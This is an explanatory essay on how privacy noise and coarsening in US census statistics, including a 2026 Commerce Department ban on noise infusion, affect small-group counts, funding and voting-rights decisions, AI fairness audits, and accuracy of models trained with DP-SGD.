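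The algorithm has already fixed the tract's total, so it must subtract these extra people from blocks with positive counts. Suppose the total is correct at 40 and the noise is typical: three of the empty blocks get +2, three get 0, three get −2, and the inhabited block gets 0. The measurements that aren't negative add up to 46, six too many. The best fit subtracts 1.5 people from each of the four blocks with a positive count. Before rounding, this leaves 38.5 people in the inhabited block and half a person in each of three empty ones. The method has therefore counted some of the group in blocks where none of them live.

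The inhabited block would lose more if there were more empty cells. Abowd and colleagues found that even very precisely measured totals became less accurate when the algorithm fitted them together with thousands of detailed counts. They reduced the problem by having the algorithm calculate the totals before the detailed counts. They also stress that the noisy measurements themselves are unbiased, which is why some researchers wanted the Bureau to release them.

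Kenny and colleagues reported a related distortion in *Science Advances* in 2021. Using demonstration data, they found that the system undercounted racially or politically mixed precincts. They concluded that it could prevent states from drawing districts of equal population as courts currently require. They also found that a person's race could still be predicted accurately from their name and address.

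The Bureau's researchers rejected the last point, because such predictions come from facts about groups, which differential privacy isn't designed to hide. They were right, but they didn't address the undercount in mixed precincts. Abowd and colleagues cite Wright and Irimata, who concluded in a 2021 study for the Bureau that the redistricting data were fit for drawing districts and for scrutiny under the Voting Rights Act. The two sides were partly asking different questions, since data can be accurate enough for whole districts and still be wrong about many of the precincts inside them.

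### What happened to counts of tribal areas

The Bureau tested successive versions of the system on the 2010 census and released the results as demonstration data, which users could compare with the published 2010 counts. These comparisons supply most of the evidence on small populations. They do not measure errors in the 2020 census, and the system changed a good deal between the first release and the last.

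The National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020) records a workshop where two researchers presented findings on the first release, from October 2019. Randall Akee found that the counts of American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations were systematically too low. The counts fell for nearly all reservations with up to 5,000 such residents. In Arizona, some fell by as much as half, and only the Hopi count rose. Norman DeWeaver calculated that the median difference was 4% for reservations with 500 or more people and 52% for smaller ones. For 12 reservations in Washington State, the count of children of the age for childcare programs fell by 50%.

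Matthew Berman, another participant, traced the losses to post-processing. The number of Native residents in a village can't exceed the village's total population. If 80 to 90% of residents are Native, the count can fall much further than it can rise, so on average it falls. Berman also described Alaska Native areas that had been uninhabited for decades but still had seasonal fishing cabins. The algorithm kept the number of housing units exact and placed perhaps 10 to 20 people in them.

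By April 2021 the Bureau had revised the algorithm, and it released versions with budgets of ε = 4.5 and ε = 12.2. The National Congress of American Indians analyzed both. At 12.2, 265 of the 617 tribal areas lost population and 280 gained, so losses were no longer nearly universal. Eighteen areas lost more than 10% of total population, compared with 41 at the smaller budget. For people who reported American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race, about 60 areas lost more than 10%. Two areas with fewer than 15 people dropped to zero. The final redistricting budget was larger than both, so the official counts probably have somewhat smaller errors.

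The demonstration files of April 2023 are the closest evidence to the final data because they used the Bureau's production settings. Gregg, Trostle and Liebler (2023) found in a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis working paper, *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data*, that the typical error was now close to zero, except that total populations still came out low in the smallest areas. But the count of people who were only American Indian or Alaska Native was still up to 38% too low in some areas and up to 20% too high in others. Even in areas with 100 to 500 such residents, it could be 29% too low. These are the extremes, and the paper leaves out areas with ten or fewer such residents, where the percentages would be larger still.

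So the Bureau largely removed the systematic bias that Akee had found, but not the random error in individual places. People outside the Bureau cannot repeat these comparisons for 2020 because they have no unprotected counts.

### Tables the tribes no longer get

Gregg and colleagues also examined a loss of detail that noise did not directly cause. In 2010, a tribe with at least 100 members in an area received 71 tables for that area, including a count for each sex in 104 age categories. For 2020, the Bureau planned to base the amount of detail on the group's size. A tribe with 22 to 999 members in a county or tribal area would get only a total, and one with 1,000 to 4,999 would get four age groups for each sex. A tribe would need at least 20,000 members to get the full set of 23 age groups.

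Gregg and colleagues applied these thresholds, which were still provisional, to the 2010 data. More than 80% of the entries for a tribe in a particular tribal area would have been reduced to a single total. Nationally, a tribe needed at least 500 members to get any age detail, and about 40% of tribes had fewer. In 2010, 394 people gave their tribe as Prairie Island Indian Community, and the Bureau published their numbers by sex and age. Under the new rules it would have published only the total. Tribes with fewer than 100 members would have gained slightly, because the Bureau had previously published no data for them.

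Shortly before the 2020 tables came out, the Bureau acknowledged to the Associated Press that it had reduced the number of tables because of privacy concerns (Schneider and Lee, 2023, *Tribal nations face less accurate, more limited 2020 census data*). New Mexico's state demographer expected 16 of the state's 22 populated tribal areas to get only four age groups for each sex, and two pueblos to get none.

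Unlike the redistricting data, these tables come with margins of error. In the Bureau's trial version, the published number of a tribe's members in a tribal area was within 11 of the census count 95% of the time. At the national or state level, it was within three.

### Noise, undercount and an audit's denominators

The census count is itself an estimate of how many people live in a place. A follow-up survey by the Bureau found that the 2020 census had missed 5.6% of American Indians and Alaska Natives on reservations. The 2010 figure was 4.9%, a difference within the survey's margin of error. For a group of 1,000, a 5.6% undercount means 56 missing people, much more than the margin of 11 from noise. The two are about equal for a group of 200. For a group of 100, the undercount is about six people, so the noise may well be the larger error.

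Combining areas reduces the relative error from noise but not from an undercount. Suppose an auditor adds up 50 groups of 100 people. If the noise in each group is independent, the margin of error on the total of 5,000 is about 78 people, or 1.6%. An undercount of 5.6% would still omit 280 people. If the system had dealt with the people the census missed, the undercount would also make failure rates look too high, so a true rate of 10% would appear as 10.6%.

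How much the noise matters depends on the rate the auditor is measuring. If a benefits system wrongly rejects 10% of a group of 100 people, chance variation gives the estimated rate a relative standard error of 30%, while a margin of 11 on the group's size adds only about 6%. Removing the noise would hardly improve the estimate. But if the auditor wants to know whether a program reached 90% of the same group, chance contributes only about 3%, and the noise remains the larger source of error until the group has about 280 members. Noisy denominators are therefore a greater concern for auditors checking that a system covers nearly everyone it should than for those looking for rare errors.

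The worst cases among tribal areas would matter in either kind of audit. Suppose a system wrongly rejected six people in an area with 60 Native residents. The true rejection rate is 10%, but an auditor using a published count that was 38% too low would calculate 16%. The inflated rate might prompt a closer look, whereas a published count of zero could lead an auditor to skip the area. An uninhabited village with a published count of 15 might look like a community that the system had failed to reach.

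The system's own record of how many people it processed is a better denominator for an error rate than the census, when an auditor can get it. If only census counts are available, the auditor should combine blocks into larger areas, as the Bureau recommends. An auditor studying one reservation can do little of this, because combining it with other areas would hide the results for that reservation. Auditors should also check how large the figures from separately protected tables are before dividing one by another. The algorithm protects data on people and on housing separately, and Abowd and colleagues warn that dividing one by the other to get average household size gives unreliable results in sparsely populated areas.

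Comparisons over time are also difficult. If a tribal area's population appears to have fallen by 10% since 2010, the cause may be migration, a change in the undercount, data swapping in the 2010 census or noise added to the 2020 census. The share of the population that a system appears to serve could then rise by about a tenth, even if it served the same people.

Auditors who don't know people's race can estimate it from their surnames and census data on the racial mix of their neighborhoods. Kenny and colleagues criticized the Census Bureau because such predictions remained accurate after it added noise to the data, but that accuracy helps these auditors. The finding covers predictions across many people and places, though, so it offers little help to an auditor studying a single small American Indian reservation.

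For many tribes, the thresholds are a greater obstacle than the noise. An auditor who suspects that a system fails older women in a tribe of 394 people has no published count of those women to use as a denominator. The tribe's enrollment records may provide a count, but they cover only enrolled members, while the census counts anyone who names the tribe on the form.

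## The 2026 ban on noise in US census statistics

On June 4, 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned noise infusion in all of the Bureau's statistical products. The ban is part of Department Administrative Order 216-26, which took effect the same day and also binds the Bureau of Economic Analysis. In the order, the department names accurate and objective information as a primary goal and ranks the permitted methods of protecting privacy. The agencies should coarsen data first. They may suppress figures only as a last resort, where the law rules out coarsening or where coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

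The order does not override any statute, so Title 13 of the US Code still requires the Bureau to keep people's answers confidential. *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* (Jarosz, Lee and Dick, 2026) reports that Acting Director George Cook told a statisticians' conference in August that the Bureau's reading of Title 13 has not changed. That reading still rules out tables from which someone could rebuild and identify individual records. The Bureau therefore has to meet the same standard with fewer methods. Before the ban, it had listed ten ways to protect block populations in the 2030 census, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*. The ban rules out at least five of them: three kinds of swapping, synthetic data, and noise in individual records.

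### What the Bureau counts as noise

The Bureau reads the ban as covering swapping and synthetic data as well as added random values. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) quotes Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, who explains that academic work and the Bureau itself have long classed swapping as noise infusion, and that swapping changes values in records that Title 13 protects. The ban therefore rules out both the 2020 system and swapping, the older method it replaced. Synthetic data can still be used to fill gaps and test code, but not as the final protection for a published product.

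The Bureau still allows probabilistic rounding as a form of coarsening because it leaves the underlying records intact. A count of 42, for example, becomes 40 with a probability of 60% and 45 with a probability of 40%, so the rounded count is correct on average. Statistically, this hardly differs from adding noise, since the error is random and its distribution is known. Hart adds that the Bureau has excluded 2030 census products from this permission and will approve other uses one product at a time. The Bureau will also keep adding noise to one set of employment statistics for now, because about a dozen states require it in their agreements to supply the data.

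### The argument over accuracy and trust

The government argues that noise makes statistics less accurate and that people stop trusting figures they know to be altered. Commerce spokesperson Kristen Eichamer said that indiscriminate noise had "ultimately undermined confidence in the department's products", but did not respond when NPR asked for examples (Connecticut Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026)). Bureau leaders added in August that users can see coarsening and suppression and allow for them, but that noise is hard to explain. This argument has some merit, since a table that puts residents in an uninhabited village, as the 2020 system's first test release did, is difficult to defend to anyone who knows the village.

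Critics of the ban reply that the risk of identification remains, so detail must be removed instead. John Abowd, the former chief scientist who led the move to differential privacy, told NPR that coarsening "is guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically". The last redistricting file without noise dates from 1980. Jarosz and colleagues note that it had less detail on race, no count of people of voting age, and block figures for only some areas. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) warns in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) that even county figures may be hard to publish for such places. APDU opposes the order and says that critics of the 2020 method have also expressed deep concerns about it. A demographer can object to the errors that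 the 2020 system introduced and still prefer an imperfect count of a small town to none.

The two sides also disagree about who should decide. Michael Hawes, a Bureau statistician who chaired the August session, called the balance between accuracy and confidentiality "inherently a policy decision". Hart agrees, and argues that the Bureau presented its earlier choices of ε as technical when they were policy decisions. Several people in the audience replied that setting the priority is a policy decision but choosing the method is not. Their argument is stronger, because a department that wanted more accuracy could have ordered a larger privacy budget, which adds less noise, without banning the method. Jarosz and colleagues also report that the Bureau's leaders supported the change with anecdotes but no substantial research.

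The department issued the order without a period for public comment, as Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out. Senator Elizabeth Warren has since asked whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts, according to Brookings' *What’s the noise?*

### What had changed by December 2026

The first visible effect was a delay in publishing estimates from the American Community Survey (ACS), which asks a sample of households each year about subjects such as work, schooling and language. In August the Bureau postponed the one-year estimates for 2025 and gave no new date. It had published the one-year estimates in early or mid-September in each of the previous three years. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, wrote to the commerce secretary on September 4 to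 ask for a solution. The Bureau published the estimates on October 29.

Many data users had expected less detailed tables. In *ACS Data Delay* (2026), an online discussion that Jarosz started in August, Mark Mather of the research organization PRB wrote in September that "some loss of detail seems unavoidable." The best available check is CTData's *The Census Bureau Has Implemented a New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), which compared a sample of the new tables, chosen for their small cells, with those for 2021 to 2024. It found "no conclusive evidence" of systematic changes or reduced data availability.

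CTData's result is good news for auditors who work with large areas, but it is a weak test of critics' fears. The one-year estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a few simplified tables, so they never included the small counties and neighborhoods most at risk. CTData also examined only a sample, and a table can keep all its cells while giving less protection to the people counted in them.

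The five-year estimates will be more informative because they extend to block groups, areas of a few city blocks. On December 4 the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working toward a January 2027 release, about the same time of year as the previous edition, which came out on January 29, 2026. But these tables will show only part of the effect, because they combine four years of data from the old system with one year under the new rules. The first edition made entirely under the new rules will cover 2025 to 2029.

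The survey could not supply a usable count of a group of 40 people under either policy. The Census Bureau (2026) says its five-year file of individual survey records covers about 5% of the population. A simple random sample of that size would include about two of the 40, and the estimate would have a standard error of about 28. Auditors of very small groups depend on the full census, so the decisions about the 2030 census matter more to them than the survey policy.

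The Bureau plans to publish demonstration data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. The data will include a simulated version of the unprotected census file, so outsiders can measure how much each proposed protection reduces accuracy and detail. A new administration could revoke the order before the 2030 count.

A Bureau employee who spoke anonymously to NPR in June predicted "the end of a lot of our data production". In August the Bureau's leaders said they were not discontinuing any product because of the order. The Bureau has not yet found a replacement for the noise in County Business Patterns, a set of local business statistics, but most economic indicators already relied on suppression and will change little. Leaked plans for the 2030 census are a greater threat to audits by race. According to Jarosz and colleagues, these plans cite the order as grounds for dropping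 race, ethnicity and sexual orientation from the form. If the Bureau dropped race, auditors could no longer get new counts by race from the census, whatever method the Bureau used to protect the remaining tables.

### Forty people in a county

Suppose a county has 40 members of a small ethnic group. An automated system that should enroll every resident in a health program has enrolled 24 of them, or 60%, compared with 80% of everyone else. The auditor has the enrollment records, but needs a census table to learn how many people the system should have enrolled. The table could show the group in any of four ways:

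| Entry in the census table | Group size the auditor can infer | Share enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy count: 43, with a standard deviation of 3 | 37 to 49, with 95% confidence | 49% to 65% |
| Count rounded to the nearest ten: 40 | 35 to 44, with certainty | 55% to 69% |
| Merged with a group of 160: 200 | 24 to 72 | 33% to 100% |
| Blank | 24 or more | Anything up to 100% |

The limits in the third row come from the enrollment records. The system has enrolled 24 members of the small group and 128 of the larger one, so between 24 and 72 of the 200 people belong to the small group.

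For this one question, rounding serves the auditor slightly better than noise. Both entries show that enrollment is well below 80%, but the rounded one gives limits that cannot be wrong, so it helps here that coarsened figures are true, as the government claims. But the result depends on how coarsely the Bureau rounds. If it rounded to the nearest 50, the table would read 50, the group could have 25 to 74 members, and enrollment could be anywhere from 32% to 96%. More noise would have a similar effect. With the margin of 11 that the Bureau gave for its trial counts of tribes in tribal areas, a published 43 would still show the gap, but a published 41 would leave it in doubt.

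The rounded count also protects people less well than the noisy one. A neighbor who knows 34 members of the group and sees a rounded count of 40 can be sure there is at least one more, because 34 would have been rounded to 30. A noisy count of 43 does not prove this, since noise could have raised the count from 34. The Bureau might have to round more coarsely than in this example to satisfy Title 13.

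Noise works better than ordinary rounding when an auditor adds up small counts. Suppose another group has four members in each of 25 counties. If the Bureau rounds each count to the nearest ten, all 25 tables show zero, and the auditor's total is zero instead of 100. With independent noise of standard deviation 3, the errors partly cancel, and the total has a margin of error of about 30. Probabilistic rounding to tens would also preserve the total on average, with a margin of error of about 48. A rounded total for all 25 counties would also work, but only if the Bureau published one for the combination of counties that the auditor needed.

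The merged category is accurate but nearly useless, because the auditor cannot tell from it whether the system enrolled a third of the group or everyone in the group. The blank is worse, and the auditor cannot assume that it stands for a very small number. A count of 40 would exceed a threshold of ten, but complementary suppression could still remove it.

### Correcting for noise and for missing categories

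An auditor can correct for random error when its average and typical size are known. One way is to add up counts, as in the 25 counties. Another is to subtract the variance of the noise when measuring how much counts differ between places. If a group's published counts have a variance of 34 across counties and the noise has a variance of 9, the true counts have a variance of about 25. This keeps the auditor from mistaking noise for real differences between counties, but the true count in any one county remains uncertain by the amount of the noise.

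These corrections work only if the Bureau discloses how much noise it added and publishes the noisy figures unadjusted. Swapping failed the first condition because the Bureau kept the swapping rates secret, and the main 2020 tables failed the second because post-processing changed the noisy counts. The ban therefore harms auditors less than it would if those tables had come with simple, published margins of error. But it also prevents the Bureau from producing tables with such margins for 2030.

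Nothing similar works for a merged category. The figure of 200 fits both a group of 40 with 60% enrolled and a group of 30 with 80% enrolled. The table would be the same in both cases, so no statistical method can use it to choose between them. Tables from more counties would not help if they merged the same two groups, because each would have the same ambiguity.

The auditor has to use information from elsewhere. The order does not affect statistics that the Bureau has already published, so an auditor could split the 200 people in the proportions of the 2020 census. If the small group made up a fifth of the combined category in 2020, the estimate would be 40. This method carries over any error in the 2020 counts and assumes that the two groups have grown at the same rate since. If ten members of the small group had moved away and ten people had joined the larger one, the auditor would still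 estimate 40 and report a failure that had not happened.

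## Funding and voting-rights decisions made from noisy counts

US officials use population counts to decide which counties must provide ballots in a second language and how much money school districts receive for poor children. Even if a statistical agency adds the same amount of noise to every count, and the errors average zero, the resulting decisions can be wrong far more often for some communities than for others. *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data* (Pujol, McKenna and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of this effect. Its simulations of three such decisions used public data and did not measure the effects of any agency's actual practice.

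### A cut-off for language assistance

Section 203 of the Voting Rights Act requires some local governments to provide election materials in a minority language. A county qualifies if more than 5% of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, belong to the language group and have limited English. The group's illiteracy rate must also be above the national average.

Suppose two counties easily meet the illiteracy condition, and the language group makes up 5.5% of voting-age citizens in each. The first county has 1,000 voting-age citizens, so the group has 55 members and the cut-off is 50. The second has 20,000, so the group has 1,100 members and the cut-off is 1,000. Both groups are 10% above the cut-off, but the first would be denied ballots in its language if noise lowered its count by five, compared with 100 for the second. If a group is m people above the cut-off, Laplace noise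 pushes its count below the cut-off with probability ½e^(−εm).

| ε | Chance of wrongly denying the group of 55 | Chance of wrongly denying the group of 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 30% | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 18% |

Pujol and colleagues found the same pattern in the data behind the official decisions of 2016. They looked at Spanish-language assistance in 5,180 jurisdictions, of which 175 qualified, and ran the rule on noisy counts 1,000 times at each privacy setting. At ε = 10, every qualifying jurisdiction got the right decision in more than 95% of runs. The share of qualifying jurisdictions that met this mark fell to 92% at ε = 1, 74% at ε = 0.1, and 33% at ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the decision was always right for Maricopa County in Arizona, which has more than four million people, but was right in 63% of runs for Knox County in Texas, which has fewer than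 4,000. By the formula above, a group three people over the threshold would have the same 37% error rate as Knox County.

DAWA, a more sophisticated privacy algorithm, made the disparities worse. It groups similar counts, adds noise to each group's total and divides the result evenly among the group's members. At ε = 0.01, its counts had 30% less overall error than counts with plain Laplace noise. But it sometimes grouped jurisdictions that qualified for assistance with ones that didn't, so a few qualifying jurisdictions received none in any run. Even at ε = 10, the worst-treated jurisdiction got the right decision less than a quarter of the time. An agency that chooses its algorithm by average error could therefore make these decisions less fair.

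Pujol and colleagues also tested a repair that changes the decision rule rather than the published counts. Officials would estimate the probability that a jurisdiction qualifies, given its noisy counts, and provide assistance whenever that probability exceeds a chosen level. At ε = 1, this could raise the lowest rate of correct decisions among qualifying jurisdictions from 54% to 80%. However, the number of jurisdictions receiving assistance without qualifying would rise from 334 to 870, about five for each one that qualifies. This tradeoff may be reasonable, since extra ballots cost money but missing ones can keep people from voting. The repair also requires noise with a known distribution, which DAWA does not have, and the law may not allow officials to change the rule.

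### How noise that averages zero moves money

The second simulation covered basic grants under Title I, a federal program for schools with many poor children. The government divides a fixed sum among school districts in proportion to how many eligible children they have, weighted by the state's spending per student. Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021) explain in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens* why noise in the counts changes even the average grant.

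Positive and negative errors in a count cancel on average when the formula using it is linear. A curved formula shifts the average result by about half the curvature times the variance of the noise. Division is a common source of curvature, because reducing a denominator raises a ratio by more than an equal increase lowers it. Fioretto and colleagues compare two Texas counties where the share relevant to language assistance is exactly 5%: Loving, with 4 people out of 80, and Terrell, with 30 out of 600. If both numbers in each ratio receive independent noise at ε = 0.1, Loving's share averages about 5.2%, while Terrell's stays almost exactly 5%. This bias is small compared with the random error, which has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points in Loving and 2.4 in Terrell.

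Post-processing adds a second bias, as it did inside the census system. If the agency replaces negative counts with zero, a true count of x rises on average by

e^(−εx)/(2ε)

At ε = 0.1, the count for a district with eight eligible children rises by 2.2 on average, while the count for one with 80 rises by almost nothing. Because total funding is fixed, the inflated counts move money from large districts to small ones. Fioretto and colleagues show that two other adjustments don't have this effect: rounding up or down at random in a way that preserves the average, and shifting all results by the same amount so that they add up to a fixed total.

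Pujol and colleagues simulated the grants for 888 districts in Michigan. At ε = 0.001, the largest districts lost half their money on average, while the smallest received 500 times their proper share. At ε = 0.1, the largest lost 0.05% and the smallest received ten times their share. The multiples for the smallest districts look too high. The smallest Michigan district in the data had eight eligible children, and by the formula above its count would average about 10 at ε = 0.1, or 1.3 times the true figure. At ε = 0.001, it would average 63 times the true figure, not 500. But the noise does shift money from large districts to small ones, and this effect was weaker in Florida, which has fewer small districts.

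A different funding rule would avoid part of the problem. In Abowd and Schmutte's *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018), an earlier analysis of Title I, each district receives a fixed amount per eligible child, and the total can vary. Each grant is proportional to the district's count, so unbiased noise would not change any district's average grant as long as the agency did not remove negative counts.

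Fioretto and colleagues suggest keeping the fixed sum but using half the privacy budget to estimate the national total of weighted children separately. Each district's grant then becomes a linear function of its count. In their tests, this removed most of the disparity without making the grants much less accurate. They also propose a correction for the bias from removing negative counts, but choosing its best strength may require the true data.

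Pujol and colleagues instead propose spending more, so that with 95% probability no district receives less than it should. This would cost an extra 8.2% at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.001 the program would need 5.7 times its original budget.

These repairs don't remove Title I's cut-offs, which the simulations of Pujol and colleagues left out. According to the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), a district needs at least ten eligible children to receive a basic grant, and they must exceed 2% of its school-age population. The U.S. Department of Education's *Census Memo 2024* gives the same minimum of ten for two other Title I grants, but with a 5% requirement. At ε = 0.1, a district with 12 eligible children would have a 41% chance of its noisy count falling below ten, and could lose all of these grants. Fioretto and colleagues suggest replacing such cut-offs with sloping formulas fitted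 to the data. This greatly reduced disparities in their tests on language assistance, but lawmakers would have to accept a statistical model in place of a simple rule.

### When noise helps

The upward bias in small counts can also benefit a minority. *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) simulated surveys in Connecticut that used noisy population counts to decide how many people to interview from each group. It reports that stronger noise inflated the count of Native residents, the smallest group, so the surveys interviewed more of them and the estimates for minorities varied less. An auditor who uses noisy counts to plan a sample might benefit in the same way, although the extra interviews would have to come from other groups or a larger survey.

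The third simulation by Pujol and colleagues, on seats in India's lower house of parliament, had mixed results. For some values of ε, noise brought each state's average representation closer to its proper share. A state entitled to 2.4 seats, for example, always gets two if officials round an exact population count, but noise sometimes gives it three, so its average can be closer to 2.4. Voters are represented under a single allocation, however, and in any single allocation noise increased the gap between the most and least favored states.

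### How extreme the strictest settings were

At ε = 0.001, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 1,400 children, more than many school districts have. The 2020 census added far less noise to its redistricting data. The standard deviations of 6 and 2 people calculated earlier correspond to Laplace noise at an ε of roughly 0.2 and 0.7, so the results at ε = 0.1 and ε = 1 are the most relevant to real statistics. The results at ε = 0.001 show what happens when noise overwhelms the data. Pujol and colleagues defend the low values by pointing out that one privacy budget has to cover everything an agency publishes, so the share for any one decision may be small.

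Evidence from the census suggests that the effects are modest in most places. In *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods*, Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023) estimated that errors from the 2020 system were similar to those from swapping and generally no larger than other census errors, but could be relatively large in places with few people. Small errors can also matter when a decision depends on a cut-off. In the voting simulation at ε = 1, one qualifying jurisdiction still got the right decision only about 55% of the time.

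### Survey error compared with privacy noise

The counts used to calculate Title I grants would be wrong even without privacy noise, because the Census Bureau has to estimate the number of poor children in each district. Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared the two sources of error in *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*. They didn't know the true numbers, so they treated the published estimates as correct, simulated new estimates with typical data errors, and recalculated the grants. They then did the same with privacy noise added at ε = 0.1.

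Data error alone cost districts about $1.06 billion that they were entitled to, and privacy noise raised the loss by about $50 million, or 4.8%, to $1.11 billion. The program's funding for fiscal year 2026 is $18.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Determining Grants Under Title I-A of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act*.

In *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”*, Cui, Gong and colleagues (2023) objected that the published estimates already contain errors, so they should not be treated as the true values. They tried two methods that pull uncertain estimates toward a common value before simulating the grants. One gave almost the same results as the original study. The other put the loss from data error at $2.39 billion, with privacy noise adding $44 million, or 1.8%. In *Response to comment on Policy impacts of statistical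 uncertainty and privacy*, Steed, Acquisti and colleagues (2023) called the proposal "a valuable improvement". The size of the loss from data error is uncertain, but in all three calculations it far exceeds the loss from privacy noise.

This comparison of national totals is a poor guide to the smallest districts. If data error has a standard deviation of 20% of the count everywhere, it is 200 children in a district with 1,000 poor children, and privacy noise at ε = 0.1, with a standard deviation of 14, hardly increases the combined error. In a district with 30 poor children, the data error is only six children, and the same noise raises the combined error to about 15. Large districts account for most of the money, so errors in small districts barely affect the national figure.

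Steed and colleagues also found that data error particularly disadvantages marginalized groups, and that changes to the funding rules can reduce the unequal effects of both data error and privacy noise. Their replication code, *Impacts of Uncertainty & Differential Privacy on Title I*, tests different eligibility cut-offs, larger budgets, averages over several years, and hold-harmless rules, which limit how far a district's grant can fall from one year to the next. In an interview for Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), the researchers recommended multi-year averages. If errors are independent from year to year, averaging five years reduces the standard deviation of the error by 55%, but it also delays extra money for districts where poverty rises quickly. Acquisti also warned against over-generalizing from the study.

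### A pass mark for an AI system

An AI audit has the same problem if it applies a pass-or-fail rule to noisy results for each group. Suppose a system fails the audit if its error rate is above 10% for any group, and its true error rate is 15% for two groups, one of 60 people and one of 1,200. The smaller group has nine errors and the rule allows six, while the larger has 180 and the rule allows 120. If the error counts have noise added at ε = 0.1, the audit wrongly passes the system on the smaller group 37% of the time, but on the larger group only about once in 800 audits. At ε = 1, the rate of wrong passes for the smaller group falls to 2.5%.

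The rule also produces false alarms. A group of 60 with three errors, a rate of 5%, has a 37% chance of appearing to exceed the limit at ε = 0.1. If a system serves 20 separate groups like this, about seven will seem to fail. If the system has to pass for every group, it will almost certainly fail the audit, even though it is well within the limit for all of them.

As with Title I, privacy noise is only one source of error. If the auditor treats the 60 people as a sample of a larger group with a 15% error rate, chance alone produces six errors or fewer 18% of the time. Noise at ε = 1 hardly changes the risk of a wrong pass, but noise at ε = 0.1 raises it to 38%.

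The auditor could catch more failures by lowering the noisy count above which a group fails, much as Pujol and colleagues would extend language assistance to more jurisdictions. But to catch the group with nine errors 95% of the time at ε = 0.1, the auditor would have to fail any group whose noisy count was above −14. This rule would also fail 91% of groups with only three errors, so it would barely distinguish good results from bad ones. Averaging several audits would help only if the developer hadn't changed the system between them. For a group of 60 at this level of noise, the auditor should usually report that the result is inconclusive.

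## Accuracy for minorities in models trained with differential privacy

Privacy protection can also cause the failures that an audit has to find. A trained model can reveal facts about the people in its training data, so some developers train models with differential privacy. The privacy guarantee then covers the finished model, however often people use it. But training this way limits how much a model can learn from any one person, so it can be less accurate for a small group, where it has few people to learn from.

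### How private training works

A model's behavior depends on its parameters, which may number in the millions. For each training example, the software can calculate a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error on that example would change with each parameter. The gradient is usually small for an example the model already handles well and large for one it gets badly wrong. Ordinary training (stochastic gradient descent, or SGD) averages the gradients of a random batch of examples, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this thousands of times.

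The private version is called DP-SGD. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, set out its steps:

1. Draw a random batch and calculate a separate gradient for every example in it.
2. Clip the gradients: shorten any that is longer than a fixed limit, the clipping norm, to exactly that length, without changing its direction.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random noise to the total for every parameter, in proportion to the clipping norm.
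4. Divide by the batch size, adjust the parameters and start again.

Clipping limits the sensitivity because no example can change the sum of the gradients by more than the clipping norm. Each round uses some of the privacy budget, and the developer stops training before the total privacy loss exceeds the chosen ε.

Suppose the clipping norm is 1. Clipping leaves a typical example's gradient of length 1 unchanged but shortens an unusual example's gradient from 5 to 1. In a batch with 254 typical examples and two unusual ones, this reduces the unusual pair's share of the total gradient length from 3.8% (10 of 264) to 0.8% (2 of 256). Training then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.8 to each parameter. If the typical gradients all point the same way, the noise in that direction is 0.3% of their total, compared with at least 40% for the unusual pair. Much of the noise cancels out over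 thousands of rounds, but the model also needs more rounds to learn from the shortened gradients, and each round weakens the privacy guarantee.

### The first evidence of unequal losses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared ordinary and differentially private training on several tasks. They gave exact accuracy figures for the handwritten-digit task and showed the other results in charts.

| Task | Larger group in training | Smaller group in training | ε | Effect of private training |
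|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | About 6,000 images of each other digit | 500 images of the digit 8 | 6.23 | Accuracy fell from 99% to 98% on 2s and from 97% to 77% on 8s |
| Gender from faces | 29,500 lighter-skinned faces | 500 darker-skinned faces | Target below 10 | Larger loss on darker-skinned faces |
| Sentiment of tweets | 60,000 in Standard American English | 1,000 in African-American English | 3.87 and 8.99 | Almost no errors on the larger group, a large loss on the smaller |
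| Type of animal or plant | 20,574 birds | 1,119 ray-finned fish | 4.67 | Little loss on large classes, clear losses on small ones |

If 8s were as rare in use as in training, the 20-point drop on them would lower the model's overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

The digit test also shows that the harm comes from clipping and noise together, since accuracy on 8s was 93% with either one alone. With both, the gradients for 8s still averaged about 110 in length at the end of training, compared with 11 for the common digits. Clipping them to a length of 1 therefore shortened them by about 99%. The model still had much to learn about 8s but could take only tiny, noisy steps. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but used more of the privacy budget.

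The face result is less certain than the digit result. The darker-skinned faces came from a different photo collection, so the type of photo, as well as skin color, may have reduced the model's accuracy. The test set had the same proportions as the training set, so it included only about 83 darker-skinned faces. Group size also does not fully explain the differences in accuracy, since reptiles were fairly rare in the nature photos and both models recognized them well. In a further test on 72 combinations of age, gender and skin color, the groups that lost the most accuracy tended to be those for which the ordinary model was already less accurate.

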